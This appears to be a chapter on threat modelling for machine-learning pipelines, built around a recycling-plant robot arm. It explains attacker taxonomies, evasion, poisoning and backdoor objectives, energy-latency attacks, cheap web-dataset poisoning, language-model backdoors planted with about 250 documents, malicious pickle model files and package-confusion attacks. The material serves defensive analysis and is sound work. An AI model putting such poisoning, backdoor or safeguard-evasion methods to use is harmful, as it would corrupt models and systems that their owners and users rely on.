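Both rules apply to their dataset *D*, which combines data from a hostile source, *D₁*, with data from a trusted one, *D₂*. At the recycling plant, *D₁* could be the photographs from a site where the attacker works, and *D₂* those from the integrator's test line.

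1. Over *D₁* the attacker can make limited changes. The labellers look at every photograph and would reject an obvious fake, so the changes have to be subtle.
2. Over *D₂* the attacker can do nothing, not even read it.
3. Over *D* the attacker can contribute, because material enters through *D₁* while the rest stays out of sight.
4. Over the model trained on *D*, the attacker has influence.

The first three steps are in the paper, and the fourth applies the rule for dependencies. If nobody checked the photographs from *D₁*, the attacker could change them at will, which would amount to making limited changes to *D* rather than only contributing to it.

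These names describe the kind of access but not the amount. The attacker "contributes" to *D* whether *D₁* supplies 1% or 60% of the photographs, although the share could determine whether the poisoning works. It makes sense to write the share next to the capability.

An attacker's access doesn't always weaken from one system to the next. When one system's output goes straight into another as input, the attacker has as much control over the input as over the output. For example, a robot arm's controller acts on the label "bottle" exactly as it arrives, so anyone who can rewrite labels on the way to the controller has complete control of that input. These handovers often happen between two companies, and each may assume that the other checks the data.

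Permissions can limit how far an intrusion spreads. A training job needs to read the photographs but not change them. If the integrator gives it read-only access to the store, someone who breaks into the job can spoil the model being trained but can't alter the photographs used to train later ones. Validation also needs only read access to its dataset, although an attacker there could still falsify the results and so influence what the engineers do next.

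### An attacker in seven parts

Duddu and colleagues write an attacker as a tuple, an ordered list, of seven sets:

TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

The last column below describes a worker at the plant who puts stickers on rubbish and wants the arm to take it for bottles.

| Part | What it records | Possible values | The worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obj | Objectives | Evasion, poisoning, backdoor, model extraction, several attacks on privacy, or discriminatory behaviour | Evasion |
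| Role | Place in the pipeline | The eight roles above | Client |
| Cap | Whether the attacker breaks the rules | Honest-but-curious or malicious | Malicious |
| Opt | Whether the attacker learns from earlier answers | Adaptive or non-adaptive | Adaptive |
| K_M | Knowledge of the model | No access; black-box or grey-box, each with labels, top scores or all scores; white-box | Black-box, labels only |
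| I | Queries allowed | None, one, a fixed number or unlimited | As many items as fit into a shift |
| K_D | Knowledge of the data | No access; or no, partial or full overlap with the training data, with or without the true answers for test examples | No overlap, true answers known |

"Capability" here means only whether the attacker departs from the procedure for their role, so it doesn't correspond to NIST's six capabilities or Intel's nine. "Adaptive" means that the attacker adjusts later queries after seeing earlier answers. Many machine-learning papers use it instead for an attacker who knows about the defences. Duddu and colleagues assume that knowledge by default and call an attacker without it "naïve".

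The tuple is useful for comparing experiments because researchers must state assumptions they might otherwise leave out. It also lets them combine attackers who collude. To show its range, Duddu and colleagues collected papers on seven groups of attacks, including 95 on evasion and 70 on membership inference. This is good evidence that the tuple can describe the attackers researchers write about, but those may differ from the attackers a factory faces. The tuple has no entry for staff, money, physical access or the length of a campaign, so an amateur and an intelligence service could have identical tuples.

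### RAND's five levels of resources

RAND, an American policy research organisation, filled part of this gap in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) with a scale of five "operational capacity" levels. A later RAND report on protecting AI know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same levels.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
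|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access |
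| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The levels describe operations, and one group can work at several levels. A capable criminal gang that sends the same attack to thousands of firms is working at OC2, even if it could manage OC3 against a target it cared about. The top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations anywhere reach OC5. A recycling plant is therefore much more likely to face an OC4 operation from a powerful state than an OC5 one.

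RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification. Each level is defined to include all the capacities of the levels below it, which doesn't suit insiders. They have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but RAND puts them at the same level because defending against either takes a comparable investment. At the plant, a labeller with a grudge may be unable to write code, and a gang of ten expert hackers may have nobody who can reach the belt. Recording an attacker's position separately from their capability avoids this problem.

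Attackers at a low level can still pose a significant threat. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought several kinds of attack were feasible even at OC1, including those that use exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and compromised software suppliers. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. Some equipment is also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device.

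Price is a poor guide to what the most capable attackers will target. Even if breaking into a browser costs $500,000, a state that has already developed the method can reuse it for much less, so the price doesn't rule out an attack on a recycling plant. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting publicly known attacks would understate the threat.

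All these judgements concern the theft of secrets from AI companies. RAND's feasibility scores assume the victim is an average technology company with widely available defences, and its list of attacks leaves out data poisoning. Factories may have older equipment and fewer security staff, and sabotage needs different skills from theft. The feasibility scores may therefore not apply to the recycling plant, although the scale of resources applies reasonably well.

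### IEC 62443 security levels

Industrial engineers are more likely to know the security levels in IEC 62443, the series of standards for industrial control systems. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 protects against attacks by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control and moderate motivation. Level 4 protects against attackers with the same kind of skills, extended resources and high motivation.

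The levels don't include headcounts or budgets, so two engineers may disagree about what counts as "moderate". The levels are useful for machines that move because they separate industrial skill from money. A gang skilled at breaking into office networks may not know how to make a robot arm malfunction.

An owner can also set different targets for different zones of a plant, such as level 3 for the arm's controller and level 1 for the canteen's display screens. RAND has its own security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations at the matching OC level. Both systems use the abbreviation "SL", so a contract that requires "SL3" should specify which system applies.

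### What AI help does to the cost

RAND defines its levels by comparison with what a given number of people could do in a given time. An attacker whose AI agent does the work of several specialists can therefore run an operation at a higher level without hiring anyone. This is no longer hypothetical, since Chu cites Anthropic's disclosure of what Chu calls the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. AI can also add to an attacker's knowledge, for example by explaining an unfamiliar controller. It helps much less with position, because someone still has to physically reach the belt.

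This uneven effect can change which route is easiest. In the recycling plant's attack tree, getting a backdoor into the arm's model took 10 days through the arm's computer, 21 through the registry and 13 through the training data. Suppose that an AI agent cuts the time for purely digital steps to a third (this figure, like the others, is invented). Preparing an altered model now takes 2 days and taking over an account takes 5, while getting onto the factory floor still takes 4. The route through the arm's computer therefore takes 6 days and the registry route 7, while the training data route still takes 13. The registry route was the slowest and is now only a day slower than the fastest, and it doesn't require anyone to enter the building.

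Tests on cyber ranges, mock networks on which an AI agent attempts a whole intrusion, can help replace the invented third with a measured figure. That figure applies only to the digital steps, and only as far as the mock network and its defenders resemble the real ones. Because AI models improve quickly, any threat model that estimates effort in days should include a date and name the AI system the team assumed.

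### Whether to assume a white-box attacker

Researchers often test defences against an attacker who knows everything about the model. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers, who argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

One argument for applying this to AI is that secrets about models don't last. RAND notes that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take out of the company, and that many employees need to know it. On an edge device, an attacker may be able to reach the weights themselves.

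Attackers can also succeed without knowing some of the target's secrets, such as its architecture. In one experiment, Duddu and colleagues tried to tell whether 45% or 55% of the celebrity faces used to train a model were male. When they prepared the attack on models trained without querying the target, it was right 70% of the time, with large differences between runs. When they used the target's answers to build copies of it, accuracy rose to 98% for copies with a different architecture and 99% for copies with the same one. Hiding the architecture would have made almost no difference, but restricting queries might have. The experiment covers only one type of attack on image classifiers, so secrecy may be more useful in other cases.

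The other argument is that a worst case bounds the risk, because a defence that holds against someone who knows everything should also hold against someone who knows less. Vassilev and colleagues give testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. They also point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that cryptographers rely on. Testing can't guarantee the bound, because a test can include only the attacks that its designers know, and someone may publish a better one next year. The white-box assumption also covers only what attackers know, not what they can change. A white-box attacker who can only put stickers on rubbish may do less damage than a black-box attacker who can relabel the training photographs.

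One objection to planning for white-box attacks is that it sends money to the wrong place. Vassilev and colleagues themselves call black-box attacks "the most practical", since they need only the interfaces that everyone uses. A plant could spend its whole budget hardening the model against white-box evasion while the gateway's maintenance password remains taped to the cabinet. Hardening a model can also make it worse at its task, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' pedestrian detector.

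This objection is a strong reason not to let white-box results set a budget, but it does little to rule out white-box testing itself. Much of the dispute comes from treating the four parts of the attacker's record as one. A team can assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its defences while keeping position, access and resources realistic. For the recycling plant, a sensible test would give the attacker a copy of the arm's model, a roll of stickers and a week beside the belt. It would not let the attacker rewrite the registry, because that ability belongs in a different attacker's record.

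A team may sometimes want to count secrecy as a defence, for example because the model runs only in the cloud and clients see only labels. This can be reasonable if the team records in the threat model who knows the secret, how long it is likely to last, and what an attacker could do once it leaks.

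## What the attacker wants

Attackers with the same access can have different goals. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive AI by three goals and add a fourth for generative models, which produce text, images or other content.

- Availability breakdown: other people or programs can't get timely and reliable service. At the recycling plant, labels might arrive too late for the arm to use them.
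- Integrity violation: the system does its job badly in a way that suits the attacker. The arm picks stickered rubbish as bottles.
- Privacy compromise: restricted information leaks. This covers model weights as well as personal data, because Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where many security engineers would say "confidentiality".
- Misuse enablement: someone gets round the restrictions that the owner has put on a generative model, for example by persuading a chatbot to give help that it should refuse. This attacker may be an ordinary customer.

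One goal can be a step towards another. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers often extract a model to prepare stronger attacks on it. A threat model should therefore record the attacker's final goal as well as what each step achieves.

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors as objectives

Researchers usually express an attack as a quantity the attacker tries to maximize or minimize. This quantity is typically based on the loss, *L*(θ, *x*, *y*), which is larger when the model's output is more wrong. Here θ is the model's weights, *x* is an input and *y* is the correct label for that input.

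For evasion, the attacker chooses a change δ to the input:

maximise *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. If size means the biggest change to any pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, then ε = 8 means that no pixel's brightness can change by more than 8. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label *t* minimises *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *t*) instead.

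This kind of bound suits an attacker who edits image files. An attacker with a sticker can change only the part of an object the sticker covers, but can change that part as much as they like. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) applies that restriction to stickers on stop signs. The attacker also has to average the loss over many apparent sizes of the sign, because it looks larger as a car approaches.

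For poisoning, the attacker chooses a set of examples *P* to add to the clean training data *D*:

maximise *L*(θ\*, *V*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises *L*(θ, *D* ∪ *P*)

*D* ∪ *P* is the two sets combined, *V* is the set of examples on which the attacker wants the model to fail, and the loss on a set is the average over its members. A realistic version also limits the size of *P*. The problem has two levels because the attacker chooses the data first and the victim then trains on it. Checking one candidate *P* exactly would take a whole training run, so attackers often use approximations, or prepare the poison on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the victim's. If *V* covers every kind of input, the goal is availability breakdown, since a model with useless answers counts as unavailable, as in STRIDE-AI. If *V* contains a few chosen items, the goal is an integrity violation.

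For a backdoor, the attacker wants weights that do two things at once:

minimise *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + λ*L*(θ, *T*(*x*), *t*), averaged over ordinary inputs *x*

*T*(*x*) is the input with the trigger added, *t* is the output the attacker has chosen for it, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The first term keeps accuracy high on clean inputs, and the second makes the model produce the chosen output on triggered ones. An attacker who can't edit the weights directly has to choose training examples that cause the victim's own training to produce such weights. An accuracy test on clean photographs measures only the first term, so a backdoored model can pass it.

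### From a wrong output to its consequence

All three objectives concern the model's output, but an attacker who wants a crash needs more than a wrong output. It helps to separate the output, its effect on the system, and the physical or financial consequence.

Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign. The wrong output is that a car's detector doesn't report the sign in a video frame. The effect on the system is that the car crosses the stop line without braking. The consequence might be a collision, or nothing if the junction is empty.

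Wang and colleagues tested how often attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector also make a car run the sign. They printed stop signs carrying published attacks, filmed them along a real road, and fed the detection rates into a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control software. The most effective attack hid the sign from the detector it targeted 71.2% of the time. But at 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car run the stop sign in conditions where it normally stopped.

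The tracker stopped the attacks. It keeps a record of objects between frames, and with the settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software it drops an object only after six consecutive frames without a detection. In one case the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and between 15 and 20 metres away the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames. The simulation treated frames as independent, which makes the chance of missing any given six in a row less than one in a million. On a real road, a sticker that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so the tracker may protect less than this result suggests.

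The team then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances just before the car must brake. For one attack at 35 mph, success against the detector rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while the share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from 0% to 100%. At 25 mph, the same attack made the car cross the line in only 10% of runs, even after extra tuning. Each condition had only ten runs, but the differences are large enough to show that the detector's error rate is a poor predictor of what the car will do.

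In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, a success rate of 6.67%. The average in the papers that introduced the attacks was 51.6%. One likely reason for the difference is that many of these cars remember a sign and its position until they have passed it.

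This memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to get a fake one accepted. To hide a sign, the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. If an attack works half the time at each of ten independent moments, it will hide a real sign in about one attempt in a thousand and get a fake one accepted in about 999. A team that has tested only attacks that hide signs could easily overestimate how safe the memory makes its car.

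System-level measures of success also need care. Route completion falls both when a car freezes and when it leaves the road, so *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts the two outcomes separately. *ReasonBreak* (2026) subtracts the deviation that occurs without an attack and requires the remainder to last for several time steps, so that a momentary wobble doesn't count as a successful attack.

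At the recycling plant, a wrong label may only cost money. If the model labels a can "bottle", the arm puts it with the plastic, and the buyer may pay less for the contaminated bale. A metal detector in front of the baling machine would catch the can even though the model had mislabelled it.

### Slowing a system or flooding its operators

According to Smith and Ingram, intruders have traditionally wanted higher privileges, a route further into the network, or data to steal. When a system contains AI, intruders may instead manipulate the AI's outputs to slow the system down, or flood it with false positives until its decisions become unreliable. Smith and Ingram add that this can erode trust in the system and cause failures in other systems that depend on it.

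This kind of attacker may not care which objects the model gets wrong. Suppose the arm stops whenever a camera detects a hand near it, and someone causes forty false detections in a shift. Each false detection seems safe because it only stops the arm, but a tired operator may switch the check off, and the arm will then keep moving when a real hand is near it. An analyst who asks only whether the model could miss a hand would overlook this attack.

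Sometimes the attacker only wants to cause an unnecessary stop. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), false data shared between vehicles made a simulated car brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs.

### Energy-latency attacks

In an energy-latency attack, the attacker changes only one part of the evasion objective, replacing the loss with the energy or time that the model uses. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a paper on "sponge" inputs by Shumailov and colleagues, who in one case study made Microsoft Azure's translator respond 6,000 times more slowly.

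Ordinary denial of service usually relies on many requests. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, explain that a latency attack can instead make a single normal-looking request require a lot of computation. Many object detectors, for example, propose several overlapping boxes for each object and then compare the boxes to remove duplicates. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and 499,500 for 1,000. An image that produces many phantom boxes therefore slows the detector down, even if the detector discards them all and gives the right answer. Limiting the number of boxes in the final output doesn't help, because the comparisons happen first. Other latency attacks make a language model write a longer answer, or stop a network from finishing early on easy inputs.

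Whether the slowdown matters depends on the rest of the system. Suppose the arm has 100 milliseconds to label an item and normally takes 60, including 5 to compare boxes. Comparing boxes would have to take more than nine times as long before the arm missed its deadline. If that stage normally took 30 of the 60 milliseconds, two and a half times as long would be enough. Gu and colleagues also ask whether a time limit cuts the work short, whether delays build up in a queue, and what the system does when an answer is late. If the plant stops the belt for every late label, an attacker can stop production just by causing delay.

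A vehicle may tolerate some delay and then fail abruptly. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports collision rates in simulated drives with no attacker. The rates were 0 to 25% with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, and 83 to 100% with 200 milliseconds. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that SlowTrack, an attack that adds delay to camera-based driving systems, raised the crash rate to 95%.

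How much an energy attack shortens a device's battery life depends on the model's share of the device's energy use. If the model uses half of a sensor's energy and an attack doubles the model's consumption, a battery meant to last 90 days will last 60.

An attack on timing can also reduce accuracy. *Denial of Deadline* (Tavori, Sela and colleagues, 2026) simulated a vehicle-tracking system in which a small edge model always answers and a larger cloud model improves the answer if its reply arrives within 250 milliseconds. About 4,000 valid requests, sent in bursts, filled the cloud queue faster than the provider could add capacity. The 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests rose from 92 milliseconds to 2 seconds, so the system discarded late replies and used the small model's answers.

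The delays lowered tracking quality by an average of 7.0 points on HOTA, a standard measure, which removed nearly all the benefit of the cloud model. The loss from the same delays ranged from 2.0 to 18.7 points, depending on which part of the video they hit. The attacker needed only an ordinary user's access, and a monitor that checked whether the service was responding would have detected nothing wrong.

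Other energy-latency attacks need more access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues say energy-latency attacks require only black-box access, but only three of the 19 works on attacking deployed models in Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' table include a black-box attack. Six of the others present white-box attacks that can transfer to models the attacker hasn't seen. A threat model should therefore specify the energy-latency attack before assuming that an outsider can carry it out.

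### How the aim changes the access needed

An indiscriminate attacker wants any failure, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. In evasion, the indiscriminate aim is never harder to achieve, because any attack that produces a chosen wrong label also achieves it. In poisoning, the indiscriminate aim is often harder. Vassilev and colleagues report that degrading a whole model by flipping labels may require changing a large share of the training data, and that degrading it through federated learning usually requires controlling a large percentage of the clients. Someone who controls labels may need only a few bad examples to change the prediction for one chosen item. A labeller who handles 1% of the plant's photographs may therefore be unable to degrade the whole model but still able to make it misjudge one brand of bottle.

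Stealth usually requires more access or knowledge. An attacker who wants to stop a conveyor belt immediately and doesn't mind being noticed may only need to reach a power cable. Poisoning that ruins accuracy shows up in ordinary performance figures, so a stealthy attacker has to know what the operators measure and avoid affecting those figures. Clean-label backdoors avoid suspicious labels but typically need more poisoned examples. *Beyond Crash* (2026) considers an attacker who wants a car to follow the attacker's route while still appearing to drive normally. This requires continuing influence over the steering, while causing a crash may take only brief interference.

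For a persistent effect, the attacker must either keep coming back or change something that lasts. A sticker on a street sign is a lasting change that requires no access to a computer, though a sticker on a bottle affects only that bottle. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls a few model updates during training can raise the trained model's energy use on every later input. Backdoors planted through federated learning are less durable. Most fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly, although they last longer in weights that the model rarely uses. Access to a single training round may therefore not be enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

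### Matching attackers to goals

The evidence is strongest for linking criminals with integrity violations. Vassilev and colleagues describe fraudsters who tried to fool face checks to claim unemployment benefits, phishing pages with images cropped or blurred to get past a detector, and mass emails meant to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later messages would get through. In each case the attackers wanted the wrong output because it would get them something else, such as money or a delivered email.

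There is less evidence about other attackers. Vassilev and colleagues describe real cases of evasion and poisoning but don't identify any attacker as a competitor, a state or an insider. A rival firm has an obvious reason to copy the integrator's model, and a dismissed employee might want to stop the arm, but a threat model should label these motives as assumptions. It also shouldn't rule out a goal just because no identified attacker has pursued it yet.

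## Entry points in the cloud: data, models, software and services

An outsider can often reach the cloud part of a pipeline without breaking into a data centre. The recycling plant's integrator, for example, takes in public images, model weights from an unknown third party, open-source packages and customers' queries, all of which outsiders can write or alter. These entry points differ considerably in what an attacker gains and in which control prevents the attack.

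### Public training data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would get that access and what it would cost.

Publishers of very large image datasets often distribute only a list of web addresses with captions, because storing the images is expensive or raises privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who trains on the dataset downloads the images later, after some of the domains have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the publisher and the downloader see different images.

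"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that $60 would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. That is roughly 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% across ten datasets. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had lapsed. The attacker needs money and the published list of image URLs, but no inside knowledge. They can replace images but can't change the captions or add entries.

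A second attack, frontrunning, needs only a few minutes of access. Volunteers revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes on average, but articles are copied into the official snapshot in a documented order, so an attacker can predict when a given page will be copied. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it afterwards.

Both attacks have fairly low-overhead controls. The publisher can counter split-view poisoning by recording a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The downloader can then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the ten datasets now have this check, though it also rejects harmlessly resized images. The people taking a snapshot can counter frontrunning by visiting pages in random order, or by waiting long enough for volunteers to revert bad edits.

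These controls prevent changes to data after someone has checked it. They don't stop an attacker from putting a malicious page online before the publisher indexes it. Intel calls this "contribute" access, and nearly everyone has it for web data.

### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that, at least for simple backdoors, an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed percentage of the dataset. Someone who can contribute only a tiny fraction of an enormous dataset may therefore still be able to plant a backdoor.

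The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Repeat runs and some extra dataset sizes brought the total to 72 models. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable. In these tests, an increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text.

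With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest model. Earlier work had assumed that attackers controlled about 0.1% of the data, which for this model would be roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern held in two other settings. In one, the team resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

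There are several reasons not to read this as "250 documents can take over any model":

- The behaviours were simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish is far from making a frontier model leak data.
- Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a model into a helpful and harmless assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their paper as showing that they do, but Souly and colleagues explicitly list this as an open question. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.
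- The number may not be constant everywhere. In the experiments of *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), sensitivity to poison changed with the model's size and with how far its training had progressed.

Post-training seems to greatly weaken at least one kind of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison planted in public discussions to make a model favour one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, poison making up 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points. Instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers) cut the increase to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained after tuning. Backdoors may behave differently because they rely on a secret trigger,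 while this attack shifts a preference without one.

Getting the documents into a dataset looks like the easier part. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset. That is more than 1,600 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model. It is uncertain whether anything useful to the attacker survives the rest of training. Filtering may remove some poison, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding it in a large dataset may be very difficult. The only way to completely prevent attackers from adding documents is to train only on sources that strangers can't write to, and few developers of large models could accept losing the rest of the data.

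### The integrator's own data

The labelled photographs at the recycling plant are a smaller and more controllable target. An attacker needs an account that can upload or label photographs. In federated learning, a client can send a corrupted update instead. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning result suggests that the integrator shouldn't count on a large clean dataset to dilute a few hundred bad examples, although they tested language models, not image classifiers.

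Requiring two labellers to agree on each photograph can remove most of a dishonest labeller's ability to insert false labels. If the two are drawn at random from 20, one dishonest labeller can't pass a false label alone. Two who collude will both receive a given photograph only once in 190 times, so they can't reliably mislabel a chosen item. The check doesn't help if the labellers share an administrator who can edit the finished labels.

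### Model files from public hubs

An attacker with an account on a model hub, a website where people share trained models, can upload a malicious model file and wait for a victim to download it. The file can do much more harm than a misbehaving model would, because some model files can run code on the computer that opens them.

The main problem is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which run when the file is loaded and can import and call almost any Python function. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, in early 2024, and that others exploiting the same weakness were still being found a year later. Known payloads steal credentials or give the attacker remote control of the computer.

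SafeTensors is a safer format than pickle because it stores only the weights, with no instructions to abuse. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle model. About 21% contained only pickle models, and people downloaded these more than 400 million times a month. Many repositories offer both formats, so the pickle file remains available to software that still requests it.

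Two kinds of defence try to make pickle safe:

- Scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, one by using functions missing from the lists and the other by calling listed functions indirectly.
- Restricted loaders allow only functions on a list of safe ones. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, has used one by default since November 2024. In a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% had a model that it couldn't load. Some libraries respond by switching the protection off.

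PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses a library's source code to identify which functions its models legitimately need. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 benign ones. Its refusal to load the other 51 or so is a practical problem, since a user with a deadline may go back to the unsafe loader.

If the integrator accepts only SafeTensors files, an attacker can't run code through the model file, but the weights can still contain a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing the application so that a bad output does less harm. At the plant, that could mean a limit on the arm's speed that the model can't override.

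### What signatures and provenance records prove

Smith and Ingram advise checking pretrained models with hashes or digital signatures. A matching hash proves only that two files are the same. A hash on the same page as the download is weak protection because anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed that exact file. A provenance record lists the code, data and training job that produced the file.

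The table assumes that the publisher signs the provenance record and that the integrator checks it.

| What went wrong | Signature on the model | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaced the file on the hub | Catches it | Catches it if the record includes the file's hash |
| Someone stole the publisher's signing key | Misses it | May catch it if a separate system signs the record with another key |
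| Someone altered the weights inside the training job | Misses it | Usually misses it, because the job is genuine |
| The publisher trained on poisoned web data | Misses it | Misses it, but may name the dataset |
| The publisher is dishonest | Misses it | Misses it, because the publisher supplies the facts |

A valid signature does not prove that software or a model is safe. The standard example from ordinary software is the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network software. The attackers put malicious code into an update before the company signed it, so the update passed customers' signature checks. Customers also need to know whose key to expect, because an attacker can publish a malicious model from a lookalike account and sign it with their own key.

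Plexal and GCSCC recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and other components in a system. The list lets the integrator find every affected model once someone else has detected a backdoor, though it can't detect one itself. It also addresses the limited visibility that most people in their small survey reported, because an organisation can't check the signature on a component it doesn't know it has. In the same survey, 28%, probably five people, said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems.

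### Packages and build systems

A training job typically installs dozens of open-source packages, and each runs with the job's permissions. An attacker may be able to exploit this just by opening a free account on a public package registry and uploading a malicious package under a name likely to be installed by mistake.

In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. An attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python, and the standard installer gave PyPI priority. Smith and Ingram report that the fake package collected usernames, environment variables and files from users' home directories. Environment variables often hold passwords and keys for cloud services, so an attacker who steals them may be able to log in to those services.

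The attacker loses this route if the integrator pins the version and hash of every package, or installs only from a private index of reviewed packages. Pinning also delays security updates until someone approves them.

Taking over a genuine publisher is harder, but the attacker gains more. Smith and Ingram describe misconfigurations in the build system of TensorFlow, another major framework, that would have let an attacker publish malicious releases under the real name, so checking the name and the index would not have exposed them.

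Plexal and GCSCC report that in 2025 someone compromised a widely used login package for connecting AI agents to tools and republished it with malicious files, but they also call the case a "vulnerability". The distinction matters because users should update quickly to fix an accidental flaw, but if an attacker controls the package's releases, the update delivers the malicious code. Plexal and GCSCC's account is second-hand, so threat modellers should check the original investigation before relying on it.

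Build systems often fetch packages and scripts automatically, and different teams or vendors may maintain different stages. Plexal and GCSCC therefore count build systems among the "grey zones" where responsibility is unclear. The integrator's threat model should name the person who approves a new package.

### Exposed training clusters

Large training jobs run on clusters, groups of computers that share the work. Ray, a popular open-source framework for managing clusters, has a dashboard that accepts jobs without authenticating the sender. If the dashboard is exposed to the internet, anyone who can reach it can run code on the cluster.

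Attackers have done this on a large scale at least twice. OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* places the first wave between September 2023 and March 2024. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported a second, which their company, Oligo Security, identified in early November 2025. This time the attackers used captured clusters to find and infect others. According to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), the attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole data and used the machines to flood other targets with traffic.

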